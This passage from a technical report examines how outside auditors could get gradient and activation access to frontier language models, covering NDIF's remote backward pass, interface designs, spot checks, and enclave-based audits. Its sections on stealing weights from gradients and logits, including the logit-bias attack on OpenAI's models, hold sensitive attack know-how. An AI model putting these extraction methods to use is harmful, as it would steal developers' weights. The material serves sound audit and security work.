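Shevlane suggested two ways for outsiders to study the inside of such a model. Researchers could upload a tool that automates their analysis, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Or the developer could give deeper access to trusted researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how detailed the analysis could be before it revealed too much. Both arrangements also leave the developer in control, which is awkward when the researcher is auditing that developer. To address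 this, Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set a minimum level of access.

### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what access safety research requires. They collected safety papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020, added papers that cited them, and kept 66. They recorded which models the researchers had studied in each paper and what access they had used. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

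The researchers had internal access to the model in 32 of the papers and used open models in 22. Only six papers relied on a commercial interface alone, and five of those were evaluations. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said lack of access could determine whether they pursued a project.

Bucknall and Trager defined gradient access as seeing the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. When they checked in August 2023, none of the interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered it. Bucknall and Trager considered gradient access essential for some research on robustness, which accounted for only seven of the papers. Interpretability researchers relied more on activations, and one interviewee said all the techniques were based on them.

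These findings probably understate the demand for gradients, because a count of published papers leaves out projects that researchers dropped for lack of access. The definition is also too narrow for audits. Bucknall and Trager cite Nanda's work on attribution patching as an example of research that inspects gradients, but that method uses gradients for activations. An interface built to their definition would return one number for every weight, which few auditors need, and could omit the much smaller sets of gradients for activations and inputs.

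Their recommended research interface includes logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning and stable model versions, but no way to read or change a model's internals. They considered internals too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature, though the immaturity of the methods has become a much weaker reason since 2023. Their interviewees disagreed about whether a developer could support research on internals without revealing internal values. One thought that researchers could map where a model processes a piece of information without seeing the numbers. Another expected any such interface to reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers. NDIF's later system suggests that both were right.

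### A remote backward pass, step by step

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe that system. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a software library, and NDIF's servers run them. A request for gradients works as follows:

1. The auditor's computer loads an outline of the model, which contains the names and shapes of its parts but no weights.
2. The auditor writes code that states which activations to read or change, which quantity the backward pass should start from, and which gradients to collect. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records each operation as a node in a graph, and the links between nodes show which operation uses which result.
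3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF attaches the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory. If the model is spread over several chips, each chip receives the whole graph, and NDIF assembles the pieces of an activation before the auditor's operations use it.
5. During the forward pass, the auditor's operations run at the points where the graph reads or changes an activation. NDIF also attaches a hook to each activation whose gradient the auditor wants. A hook is a small piece of code that runs when the backward pass gets there.
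6. The backward pass starts from the chosen quantity. The hooks pass the gradients to the graph, where later operations can use them like any other value.
7. NDIF returns the values that the auditor marked for saving. It deletes the others as soon as no remaining operation needs them.

For attribution patching in the small network, the graph would read the activations at both inputs, (3, 3) and (0, 1), and collect the gradient (3, 1). It would then multiply the gradient by the changes of −3 and −2 and save only the products, −9 and −2. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' own example of attribution patching instead saves and downloads every activation and gradient it uses. For 80 layers of width 8,192 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the gradients alone would come to 655 million numbers, or 1.3 GB at two bytes each. Saving one score per layer and token would take 320 kB at four bytes per score.

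An auditor can also combine many runs in one request, so that later runs can use earlier results without the auditor downloading them. A search for inputs that make the model fail could then run entirely on the server and return only the inputs it finds. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use this feature to train a small add-on to a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

### Speed and available models

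Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, once on a computing cluster of their own and once through NDIF.

| Model | Step | Own cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Loading the model | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation patching | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Loading the model | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Activation patching | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

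NDIF keeps the models in memory, which saves the loading time, but sending the request adds roughly half a second. In the same study, NDIF was also much faster than Petals, which leaves the auditor's calculations on the auditor's computer and so sends activations there for patching and then back to the server.

None of these timings includes a backward pass, but measurements from training suggest how much time one would add. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, timed one layer of a model with 22 billion weights. The forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9, so both together took about 2.5 times as long as the forward pass alone. At that ratio, a two-second experiment would take five seconds. An audit that needs gradients only for activations can skip the weight gradients, which account for about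 half of the matrix multiplications in the backward pass.

Waiting for other users could matter more. NDIF ran requests one at a time, and in a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and offers to load other open models on demand. NDIF also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models. The service is free for research and education, but users need an American affiliation or collaborator.

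Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to adopt NDIF and keep their weights secret, but this has not needed to be proven because NDIF serves only models with public weights. In the first step, the outline on the auditor's computer would reveal how many layers the model has and how large they are. A developer that keeps these facts secret could offer a limited set of access points under invented names, but the auditor would then know less about what each one does.

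### Why an ordinary serving system cannot return gradients

Companies usually serve models with an inference engine, software that answers many requests at once as cheaply as possible. These engines make it hard to read activations and even harder to get gradients. Ko and Chen (2026) wrote a plug-in, described in *vLLM Hook v0*, because vLLM, a popular open-source engine, did not let users program a model's internal states. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes similar work on another engine, SGLang.

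The first difficulty is that an engine discards most activations as soon as the next step has used them, although the backward pass needs them. For each token and layer, the engine keeps two lists, called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones, but it keeps no record of how it computed them. So when the engine splits a long prompt into chunks, as Goodfire describes, a backward pass that starts in the last chunk cannot continue into the earlier ones.

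Engines also run faster by using routines that combine several steps of the forward pass, but these routines often have no backward version. Many engines store weights or activations at low precision, which also causes a mathematical problem. If the small network rounded its activations to whole numbers, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 would leave both activations at 3, and the gradient would be zero. A developer can ignore the rounding during the backward pass or use a more precise copy of the model. Either way, the gradient is for a slightly different function from the one customers use, and the auditor should know which function that is.

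A large model does not fit on one chip. Goodfire split Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, across eight chips. The chips exchange partial results during the forward pass, and the backward pass needs matching exchanges in the opposite direction. Korthikanti and colleagues show that where the forward pass collects pieces from all the chips, the backward pass adds up the gradients and distributes pieces of the sum among the chips.

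Training systems already solve all these problems, and every developer has one, so loading the finished model into the training system is probably easier than adding a backward pass to the inference engine. A company can offer this as a service, as Thinking Machines does with Tinker, which runs backward passes for its customers. The developer would have to confirm that the model gives nearly the same outputs on the training system as on the inference engine.

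### Sampling and expert routing

Even a training system cannot differentiate through sampling. A model draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a tiny change in those probabilities usually leaves the drawn token the same, so no gradient passes through the draw. The usual solution is to generate the text first, then feed the whole transcript back in as fixed text and backpropagate from the log-probability of the relevant part. Goodfire collects activations in the same two stages because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

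The resulting gradient shows what made this particular text likely. It misses any effect that a change in the prompt would have by leading the model to reason differently before it answers. To include such effects, the auditor can average over many replies:

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log p(y)]

Here y is a sampled reply together with its reasoning, p(y) is its probability and R is the score a grader gives it. If harmful replies score 1 and all others 0, the average is the gradient of the probability of harm. But replies that score 0 contribute nothing, so if a failure occurs once in 10,000 replies, the auditor needs about 10,000 samples for each useful backward pass.

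Expert routing causes a similar gap. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a router scores groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest. The gradient is computed with this choice held fixed. If two experts are nearly tied, a small change can replace one with the other and make the output jump in a way the gradient does not predict. Activation patching reruns the later routing decisions, so it includes the effect of a switch.

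### Reading a trillion-weight model without gradients

vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in from a British government code repository, shows how much is possible on an inference engine without a backward pass. It reads the residual stream and can steer the model by adding to it. A request names the layers, and the response carries the activations as encoded text, as vllm-lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* shows.

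The engine mixes tokens from many requests into a single forward pass, so the plug-in tracks which tokens belong to which request and steers only those in requests that asked for steering. The chips that share a layer all hold the same residual stream after they combine their results, so the plug-in needs to copy the activations from only one of them.

Its developers tested it by running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples. This took 3 minutes 22 seconds on DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights, and 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. Both runs used 16 high-end chips. In a separate test on a model with 30 billion weights, reading one layer's activations slowed the engine by only about 20%. Goodfire's system reached 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-chip machine. Using several of these machines, the company collected activations for 3 billion tokens overnight.

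vLLM-Lens offers no backward pass. An auditor can use it for probes and steering on the largest open models, but has to turn to other software for attribution patching or a gradient-guided search.

### The memory a backward pass needs

The need to keep activations is often the first objection to serving gradients. Korthikanti and colleagues counted what each layer has to store for the backward pass and arrived at 34 bytes per token for each unit of the model's width. For a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, this comes to

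34 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 22 MB per token

or 223 GB for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. That would fill almost three of the 80 GB chips they used, without counting the weights.

The formula assumes 16-bit numbers and a GPT-style layer, so the figure is only a rough guide for other designs. It also assumes the system recomputes the attention patterns during the backward pass. Storing them would take another 5as/h bytes per unit, where a is the number of attention heads, s the number of tokens and h the width. With 64 heads and 10,000 tokens, this adds about 2.6 TB. Recomputing them takes little time. Korthikanti and colleagues put the extra computation at under 3% for two very large models with prompts of 2,048 tokens.

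The count is for training, and an audit can often store less. If the auditor wants gradients only for inputs and activations, the system does not need to store the inputs to the matrix multiplications, because those inputs are used only to calculate weight gradients. It also does not need to store the masks for dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

| Stored in each layer | Bytes per unit of width, all gradients | Without weight gradients |
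|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalisation steps | 4 | 4 |
| Queries, keys and values for attention | 6 | 6 |
| Input to the MLP's nonlinear function | 8 | 8 |
| Inputs to the matrix multiplications | 14 | 0 |
| Dropout masks | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 18 |

At 18 bytes per unit, the 10,000-token prompt needs 118 GB. Storing only the input to each layer, at 2 bytes per unit, and recomputing the rest one layer at a time saves much more memory. The total falls to 13 GB, plus up to 3 GB for the layer in progress. Korthikanti and colleagues found that recomputation made their training runs take 30% to 40% longer. That slowdown matters little in an audit, so memory is a weak reason to refuse gradients. The engineers' time needed to build and maintain the interface is a larger burden.

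### Three designs for the interface

A developer who can run backward passes still has to decide what the auditor may send and what comes back.

| Design | What the auditor sends | What comes back | Can the auditor try new methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | A prompt, a quantity and a location in the model | The full gradient | Yes, at once |
| Fixed menu | Prompts and settings | Attribution scores | No |
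| Submitted code | An analysis program | Results that pass the developer's review | Yes, after review |

Raw gradients suit auditors who are developing a method or searching for failures, because each result can guide the next request. The volume of data is manageable. A 500-step search on a 1,000-token prompt would return 16 MB per step, about 8 GB in total, and a half-second delay per request would add roughly four minutes. The main objection is that gradients reveal information about the weights.

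With a fixed menu, the developer programs a few standard methods and the auditor chooses the prompts. The outputs are small and predictable, so nobody has to review each one. However, the auditor cannot fix weaknesses in the developer's implementation. For example, if attribution patching gives misleading scores because an attention head is saturated, the auditor cannot apply a correction unless the menu includes it. At a minimum, the menu should let the auditor choose the output quantity, decide which of the two prompts supplies the gradient, and check scores with activation patching.

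In Shevlane's original proposal, auditors submit code to the developer. This can support any method, including those that use weight gradients or second derivatives, and the developer can inspect the results before releasing them. But debugging is slow because each attempt has to be reviewed. If a review takes a working day, 20 attempts take four weeks. Auditors can shorten this by first developing the program on a small open model, as NDIF recommends to its own users. NNsight can also check that the shapes of all the intermediate results fit together before a request is sent. Bucknall and Trager mention a proposal from OpenMined, a non-profit, for developers to supply a mock version of their system that auditors can write code against.

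The form of the code affects how hard it is to review. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NNsight with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers run arbitrary code and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each user. An NNsight graph is a finite list of known operations, and a program can check which values the graph would return before running it. The developer could use its review of the results to hold back unwelcome findings, so it should have to give a reason whenever it withholds a result.

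A developer can offer a menu and accept submitted code on the same system, since a menu item is a program the developer has approved in advance. That combination would cover most audits, and the developer could reserve raw gradients for auditors who are inventing a method.

### Spot checks

An auditor who receives a gradient from the developer does not have to take it on trust. Estimating a full gradient from forward passes takes thousands of queries, but checking one takes only a few. The auditor picks a direction v, moves the input a small distance σ both ways along it, and compares the change in output with the change that the returned gradient g predicts:

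(F(x + σv) − F(x − σv)) / 2σ ≈ g · v

Suppose the developer returns the gradient (7, −2) for the input (2, 1) to the small network. For v = (1, 1), the prediction is 7 − 2 = 5. With σ = 0.01, the two outputs are 12.05 and 11.95, and their difference divided by 0.02 is 5, as predicted. If the developer had made a sign error and returned (7, 2), the prediction would have been 9.

A wrong gradient can pass a single check by chance. The gradient (6, −1) also predicts 5 along (1, 1), but it predicts 7 along (1, −1), where the true rate is 9. The auditor should therefore use several random directions and choose them only after receiving the gradient. A developer that knew the direction (1, 1) in advance could return (5, 0) and pass.

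In large models, rounding in the outputs may hide the change along a random direction. The output changes fastest along the gradient, and along a typical random direction in n dimensions it changes only about 1/√n as fast, which is about a ninetieth at width 8,192. Moving along the returned gradient gives a much stronger signal, but this check alone can miss entries that the developer has set to zero. If the developer returns (7, 0), the output does change at a rate of 7 in that direction, so the check passes. The auditor should do both checks and use larger steps for the random directions. Sending the same query several times first shows how much the outputs vary on their own, and so how large a mismatch must be to be meaningful.

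For these checks, the auditor needs permission to add small amounts to embeddings or activations, and outputs with enough decimal places. In a mixture-of-experts model, the auditor should repeat a failed check with a smaller step, because the first step may have switched a token to another expert.

Attribution scores need a slightly different check, because a correct score can still be a poor estimate of a full patch. In the small network, the score for moving x₁ from 2 to 0 is −14, but the output falls by only 11. To check the developer's calculation, the auditor can move x₁ just 1% of the way, to 1.98. The output falls from 12 to 11.86, and dividing this change by 0.01 gives −14, so the developer calculated the score correctly and the error comes from the method.

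All of these checks compare the interface with itself. A developer could connect the auditor to a different model and still pass them all, as long as the outputs and gradients both came from that model. To look for such a substitution, the auditor can send the same prompts to the public product and compare the replies, or the token probabilities if the product shows them. Close agreement on many unannounced prompts makes a substitution less likely, but it cannot rule out a model that differs from the public one only in rare situations.

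## What gradients reveal about the weights, and how to limit it

The developer's machines compute gradients from the weights, so an attacker might be able to recover the weights from the gradients. For a small enough model, this takes only a few gradients.

### Rebuilding the small network

Near the input (2, 1), both hidden units of the small network are on, and its output is 7x₁ − 2x₂. One gradient query returns both slopes, 7 and −2. An attacker who sees only outputs needs three queries to estimate them by finite differences, or d + 1 for a network with d inputs.

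Gradients from neighbouring regions reveal the hidden units. With x₂ fixed at 1, the gradients are:

- (0, 0) at x₁ = −2
- (1, 1) at x₁ = 0
- (7, −2) at x₁ = 2

The gradient changes each time a unit switches on. The first change, (1, 1), comes from the second unit, and the next, (6, −3), comes from the first. The attacker can now write down the whole network:

f(x) = relu(6x₁ − 3x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂)

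The original weights were 2 and −1 into the first unit and 3 out of it. The attacker can't recover these individual values, because only the products of the incoming and outgoing weights affect the output, but the copy matches the original on every input.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. The algorithm searches along a random line for the points where the gradient changes, then uses some output queries to determine the sign of each unit. For a network with d inputs and m hidden units, it needs on the order of m·log m queries, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d·m. The difference arises because a gradient contains d numbers and an output only one. Limiting the amount of data returned therefore does much more to stop an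 attacker with gradients than limiting the number of requests.

The proof does not cover language models. It requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible when a layer has more hidden units than inputs, as a language model's MLP layers usually do. Most language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their gradients have no sudden changes to search for.

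Milli and colleagues also trained copies of larger image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. A copy of a small convolutional network that read handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. The advantage was smaller for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper and more complex image models, where gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. These copies imitated the originals' behaviour but did not recover their weights.

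*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, including gradients. In one study, an attacker copied an image classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, whereas an earlier method without gradients needed 20 million. The review found the evidence on language models much less mature. It recommends running each attack with and without the explanation to isolate what the explanation adds. For an audit, this means asking what gradients add to the outputs and activations that the auditor already receives.

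### What logits and activations already reveal

If W is a language model's output matrix and a is its final activation, the logits are

z = W·a

W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000, but a has only a few thousand numbers. The length of a is the model's width, and the logits for different prompts vary in only that many independent directions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to extract information from OpenAI's commercial models. They collected logits for more prompts than the model's width and counted the independent directions to find the width. They also recovered W from the same data, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

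OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fixed reference token, until they had the logits for the whole vocabulary. They spent about $1 on queries to find that the model ada had a width of 1,024, and $4 to extract its output matrix. For babbage, which had a width of 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models but withheld them at OpenAI's request, and estimated that extracting those models' output matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

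OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper had suggested several defenses, such as removing the logit bias or refusing queries that combined it with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output matrix, and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

Gradients make this theft easier. Each logit is one row of W multiplied by the final activation a, so the logit's gradient with respect to a is that row. In the small network, the activation gradient (3, 1) consists of the two outgoing weights. An auditor who can start a backward pass from any logit and see the gradient with respect to a could copy W one token at a time.

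But an auditor who can read the final activations and the logits can work out the weights between them without gradients. In the small network, the activations (3, 3) give an output of 12 and (1, 2) give 5. The only outgoing weights that fit both are 3 and 1. For a model of width 8,192, the auditor needs 8,192 independent activations with their logits, which a few long prompts could supply. The same calculation works for any linear step whose input and output the auditor can read. If a developer already shows auditors these values, refusing gradients does not protect the weights in between.

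### Extraction from larger transformers

Recovering the rest of a transformer is much harder. Carlini and colleagues list five reasons why the attacks on relu networks do not scale to production language models:

- The models accept only tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input.
- They use other functions instead of relu.
- They contain attention, normalisation and other parts that the attacks can't handle.
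- They are orders of magnitude larger.
- Their interfaces return outputs with limited precision.

An auditor who can edit activations avoids the first obstacle, and one who receives precise internal values avoids the last. The other three remain.

Researchers made progress on recovering transformer weights in 2026. In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) showed how to recover attention weights from outputs in a simplified setting, though the paper describes this result as having no immediate implications. By December, Zheng, Chen and Dong had rebuilt a complete transformer block with about a million weights, including its attention, normalisation and MLP (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). Their copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%, even when the original ran at the 16-bit precision common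 in language models.

Zheng and colleagues did not use gradients. Their attacker knew the block's architecture, fed the block arbitrary vectors instead of tokens and read the output vector. An auditor who can overwrite a block's input activations and read its output activations has similar access, although the block in this attack did not encode token positions, as real models do. Steering and patching interfaces may therefore expose as much as gradients do.

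No published attack appears to have recovered the full weights of any large language model from its outputs, activations or gradients. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights but partial recovery as possible, so developers have good reason to protect their architecture and individual layers. No experiment so far supports the fear that an auditor could reconstruct a whole frontier model from gradients, but the progress during 2026 is a reason to review this regularly.

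Much of the research on "gradient leakage" is about recovering training data rather than weights, so it can make the danger to the weights look greater than it is. In *MineGrad* (2026), an attacker uses the weight gradients from fine-tuning to recover someone else's training text. The attack recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, and between 41.6% and 52.2% from batches of 64. An auditor who wrote the prompts already knows the text that the attack would recover. The attack matters only if the developer returns weight gradients computed on private data, as it might for influence functions.

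### How much data a gradient contains

Some kinds of gradient are much larger than others. The table assumes a model with 500 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Scores take four bytes each and all other numbers take two, so the weights total one terabyte.

| What the developer returns | Size | Requests needed to return 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One attribution score | 4 bytes | 250 billion |
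| Activation gradient for one token at one layer | 16 KB | 61 million |
| Input gradient for a 1,000-token prompt | 16 MB | 61,000 |
| Activation gradients for that prompt at every layer | 1.3 GB | 763 |
| Full weight gradient | 1 TB | 1 |

A full weight gradient is as large as the model but is not a copy of it. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) shows that the gradient for a linear layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a single token, the gradient of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries, but two lists of 8,192 numbers, the inputs and the output gradients, are enough to reconstruct them all. The gradient for one set of weights can still reveal others. In the small network, the gradient for the weights into the first unit is (6, 3), and dividing it by the input (2, 1) gives 3, the unit's outgoing weight.

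A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a whole model. At 1 GB a day, copying out a 1 TB model takes 1,000 days. A rougher copy, with four bits per weight instead of 16, still takes 250 days. Reconstructing the weights from other values could take far longer. Zheng and colleagues' attack used between 67 and 120 returned numbers for every weight it recovered. If a similar attack worked on the 1 TB model at the lower ratio, it would need about 67 TB of returned data, which would take more than 180 years to transfer under the cap.

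However, the cap does little to protect parts of the model. An attacker could extract an output matrix with 100,000 rows (1.6 GB) in under two days, and a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix (134 MB) would use about an eighth of one day's allowance. The number of layers fits in one byte, and the length of a single activation gradient reveals the model's width. An attacker could also train a different model to imitate this one using its text output, and a billion tokens take up only about 4 GB.

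The cap would also slow down a legitimate audit. The 500-step search described in the previous section returns 8 GB of gradients, which would take eight days to transfer under the cap. Running the search on the developer's machines would reduce the data returned to a few kilobytes of prompts.

### Defences and their cost to the audit

Rate limits can hinder an audit more than a theft. Suppose the developer allows 10,000 activation gradients a day, each for one token at one layer. An attacker could copy the 100,000-row output matrix in ten days, but an auditor's 500-step search on a 1,000-token prompt would take 50 days. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. This is less of a problem in an audit, because the developer knows who holds each account.

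Blocking particular layers is more precise. If the developer withholds gradients at the final activation, the auditor can't read the rows of the output matrix directly. The developer can also withhold either the input or the output of each linear step. The auditor may then miss a mechanism in the blocked layers, but the developer could reduce this risk by running attribution patching on those layers and returning only the scores.

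Scores reveal much less than gradients, but an auditor can combine several scores to recover a gradient. Suppose the developer adds up the attribution scores for both activations in the small network. Patching from (3, 3) to (0, 1) gives −11, and patching from (3, 3) to (1, 2) gives −7. An auditor who knows these activations can solve the two equations and obtain the gradient, (3, 1). At width 8,192, this takes 8,192 different patches with the same starting prompt. The developer can limit how many comparisons the auditor makes per prompt, or round the scores. Rounding usually preserves the ranking of the main components. Returning only the top 20 components reveals even less, but hides components whose scores are misleadingly low.

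With random projection, the developer multiplies the gradient g by a random matrix R and returns the shorter list Rg. If R has k rows and is suitably scaled, projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, with a typical error of about 1/√k times the product of the gradients' norms. Reducing 8,192 numbers to 64 gives an error of about 12.5% of that product. This is accurate enough to find prompts with similar gradients, and could help with influence functions. But if R is secret, the auditor can't tell which components matter, use the gradient to guide a search or check it against the model's outputs. If the auditor knows R and can request projections of the same gradient with a new R each time, 128 of them are enough to reconstruct it.

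Noise is a weak defence if an attacker can make many queries, because averaging 100 noisy copies of a gradient reduces independent noise by a factor of ten. Always giving the same answer to the same query doesn't prevent this in a ReLU network, because nearby inputs often have exactly the same gradient and the attacker can average over those instead. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at randomly shifted inputs, and found that it offered practically no protection. In another experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Noise strong enough to stop an attacker could also change the ranking of components, and it makes tampering by the developer harder for an auditor to detect.

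Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training. This limits what a model reveals about individual training records, but it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model.

Logging requests does not alter the results and can expose suspicious patterns, such as requests for the gradient of every token in the vocabulary at the same layer. Carlini and colleagues caution that attackers can often evade automated detection. The developer can also see from the logs what the auditor is investigating, and could use this to prepare for the audit's findings. An independent party could hold the detailed logs and alert the developer only to possible theft.

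Vetting and confidentiality agreements rely on the people involved to prevent leaks. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by auditors unlikely, but note that someone who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest safeguards from other industries, including temporary accounts, staff screening and separation of duties. These safeguards let the auditor use more sensitive methods, but they take time to arrange and can exclude smaller organisations. If the developer alone decides who passes vetting, it can also keep out critics.

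### RUSI's risk ratings

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a broader assessment of these risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It is based on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project and, as a developer of frontier models, has an interest in the terms of access, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert argue against blanket restrictions.

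It identifies seven categories of risk:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks, which bypass the model's safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence, in which an auditor's access stays active after the audit ends

The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Its matrix rates each risk for eight types of access, although the summary mentions six types and a later chapter seven. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and a medium rating means that the access helps but is not the main route. These are the ratings for the three types closest to the methods in an audit:

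| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
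| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |

The matrix does not rate gradients. The report includes them in its definition of white-box access, but lists only activations, weights and architecture as things an auditor might read inside a model. The high rating for theft is for copying the weights directly, so a developer can't use it as evidence that gradients are equally dangerous. Hurel and colleagues also describe all their ratings as indicative and open to revision.

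Gradients without the weights would probably be rated medium for theft of the whole model under the report's definitions, since no known attack on a large model depends on them. Jailbreaks are a more immediate concern because anyone who obtains the prompts found by a gradient-guided search can use them without access to the model's internals. Limits on gradients do not protect prompts that the auditor has already found. The report's recommendations for jailbreaks include time limits on this kind of testing and an agreed procedure for disclosing the auditor's findings.

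## Running the audit in secure hardware or on the developer's premises

An auditor who works through a remote interface has to trust the developer to run the right analysis and return the results unchanged. The developer can also read every prompt the auditor sends. Secure hardware can prove which program ran and hide each side's secrets from the other. Auditors can also work in the developer's offices, where they can examine more than they could through an interface and the developer can control what they take away.

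### How an enclave audit works

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps code and data encrypted and shielded from the machine's operator while they are in use. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties that do not trust each other can share one. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.

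Suppose an auditor wants attribution scores for the two hidden units of the small network. The audit could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the code. The developer supplies a mock model, and the auditor uses it to write the analysis. The developer checks that the analysis does not leak the weights, and the auditor checks that the developer's code does not leak the prompts. They also agree on a filter for the results.
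2. One side starts the enclave, for example on a rented cloud machine. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code it is running.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the statement with the agreed code. If they match, the developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1), both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
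5. Both sides approve the run, and the program calculates the scores by attribution patching.
6. The filter releases the scores, −9 and −2, and blocks everything else.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys the memory key, so nobody can read what is left in memory.

Neither side sees the gradient, but the auditor knows that the agreed code computed it. With a remote interface, the auditor would have to rely on spot checks to confirm this.

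An automatic filter also stops the developer from holding back unwelcome results, since the developer cannot change the rules after the run. But the filter catches only the leaks that someone anticipated, so a developer may insist that its staff review the results, which would again let it delay or withhold them.

### What attestation proves

An attestation contains hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single bit of the software. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. A common way to combine the measurements is to keep a running fingerprint M:

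M ← hash(M, hash(next layer))

The final value depends on every layer, from the operating system to the analysis program. Each side sends a fresh random number for the enclave to include in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains the public key for the encrypted connection, which prevents the operator from diverting the data to another machine.

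A fingerprint identifies a program without showing what it does. To connect the fingerprint to the program's behavior, the auditor or someone the auditor trusts must be able to rebuild the program from its source code and get an identical file. This is impossible for the lowest layers, because the chip manufacturers keep that code secret. Even a perfect match does not show that the code is correct. If the agreed program contained a sign error, the enclave would produce a valid attestation for the wrong scores.

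Trask and colleagues say that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break these guarantees, as long as the chip's secrets do not leak. The choice of operator therefore matters. If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights never leave its premises, and the hardware mainly protects the auditor's tests and the integrity of the results. But physical control of the machine gives the developer more opportunity to attack it. On another company's cloud, the enclave has to protect the weights too.

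Sometimes one side also wants to keep part of its code secret. Trask and colleagues propose that this side hide those lines and the enclave confirm that they call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. This keeps the auditor's prompts from leaking, but it doesn't prove that the hidden code runs the model in the usual way. Code that uses only approved additions and multiplications could still treat some prompts differently.

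### Whether the audited weights are the public ones

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for the enclave provider Tinfoil, lists among the benefits of attestation that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. Auditors can verify this themselves only if the model is open. An enclave can calculate a fingerprint of the weights it loads and include it in the results, which the auditor can check against a downloaded copy of the weights. With a closed model, the auditor has to trust the developer that the fingerprint belongs to the model the public uses.

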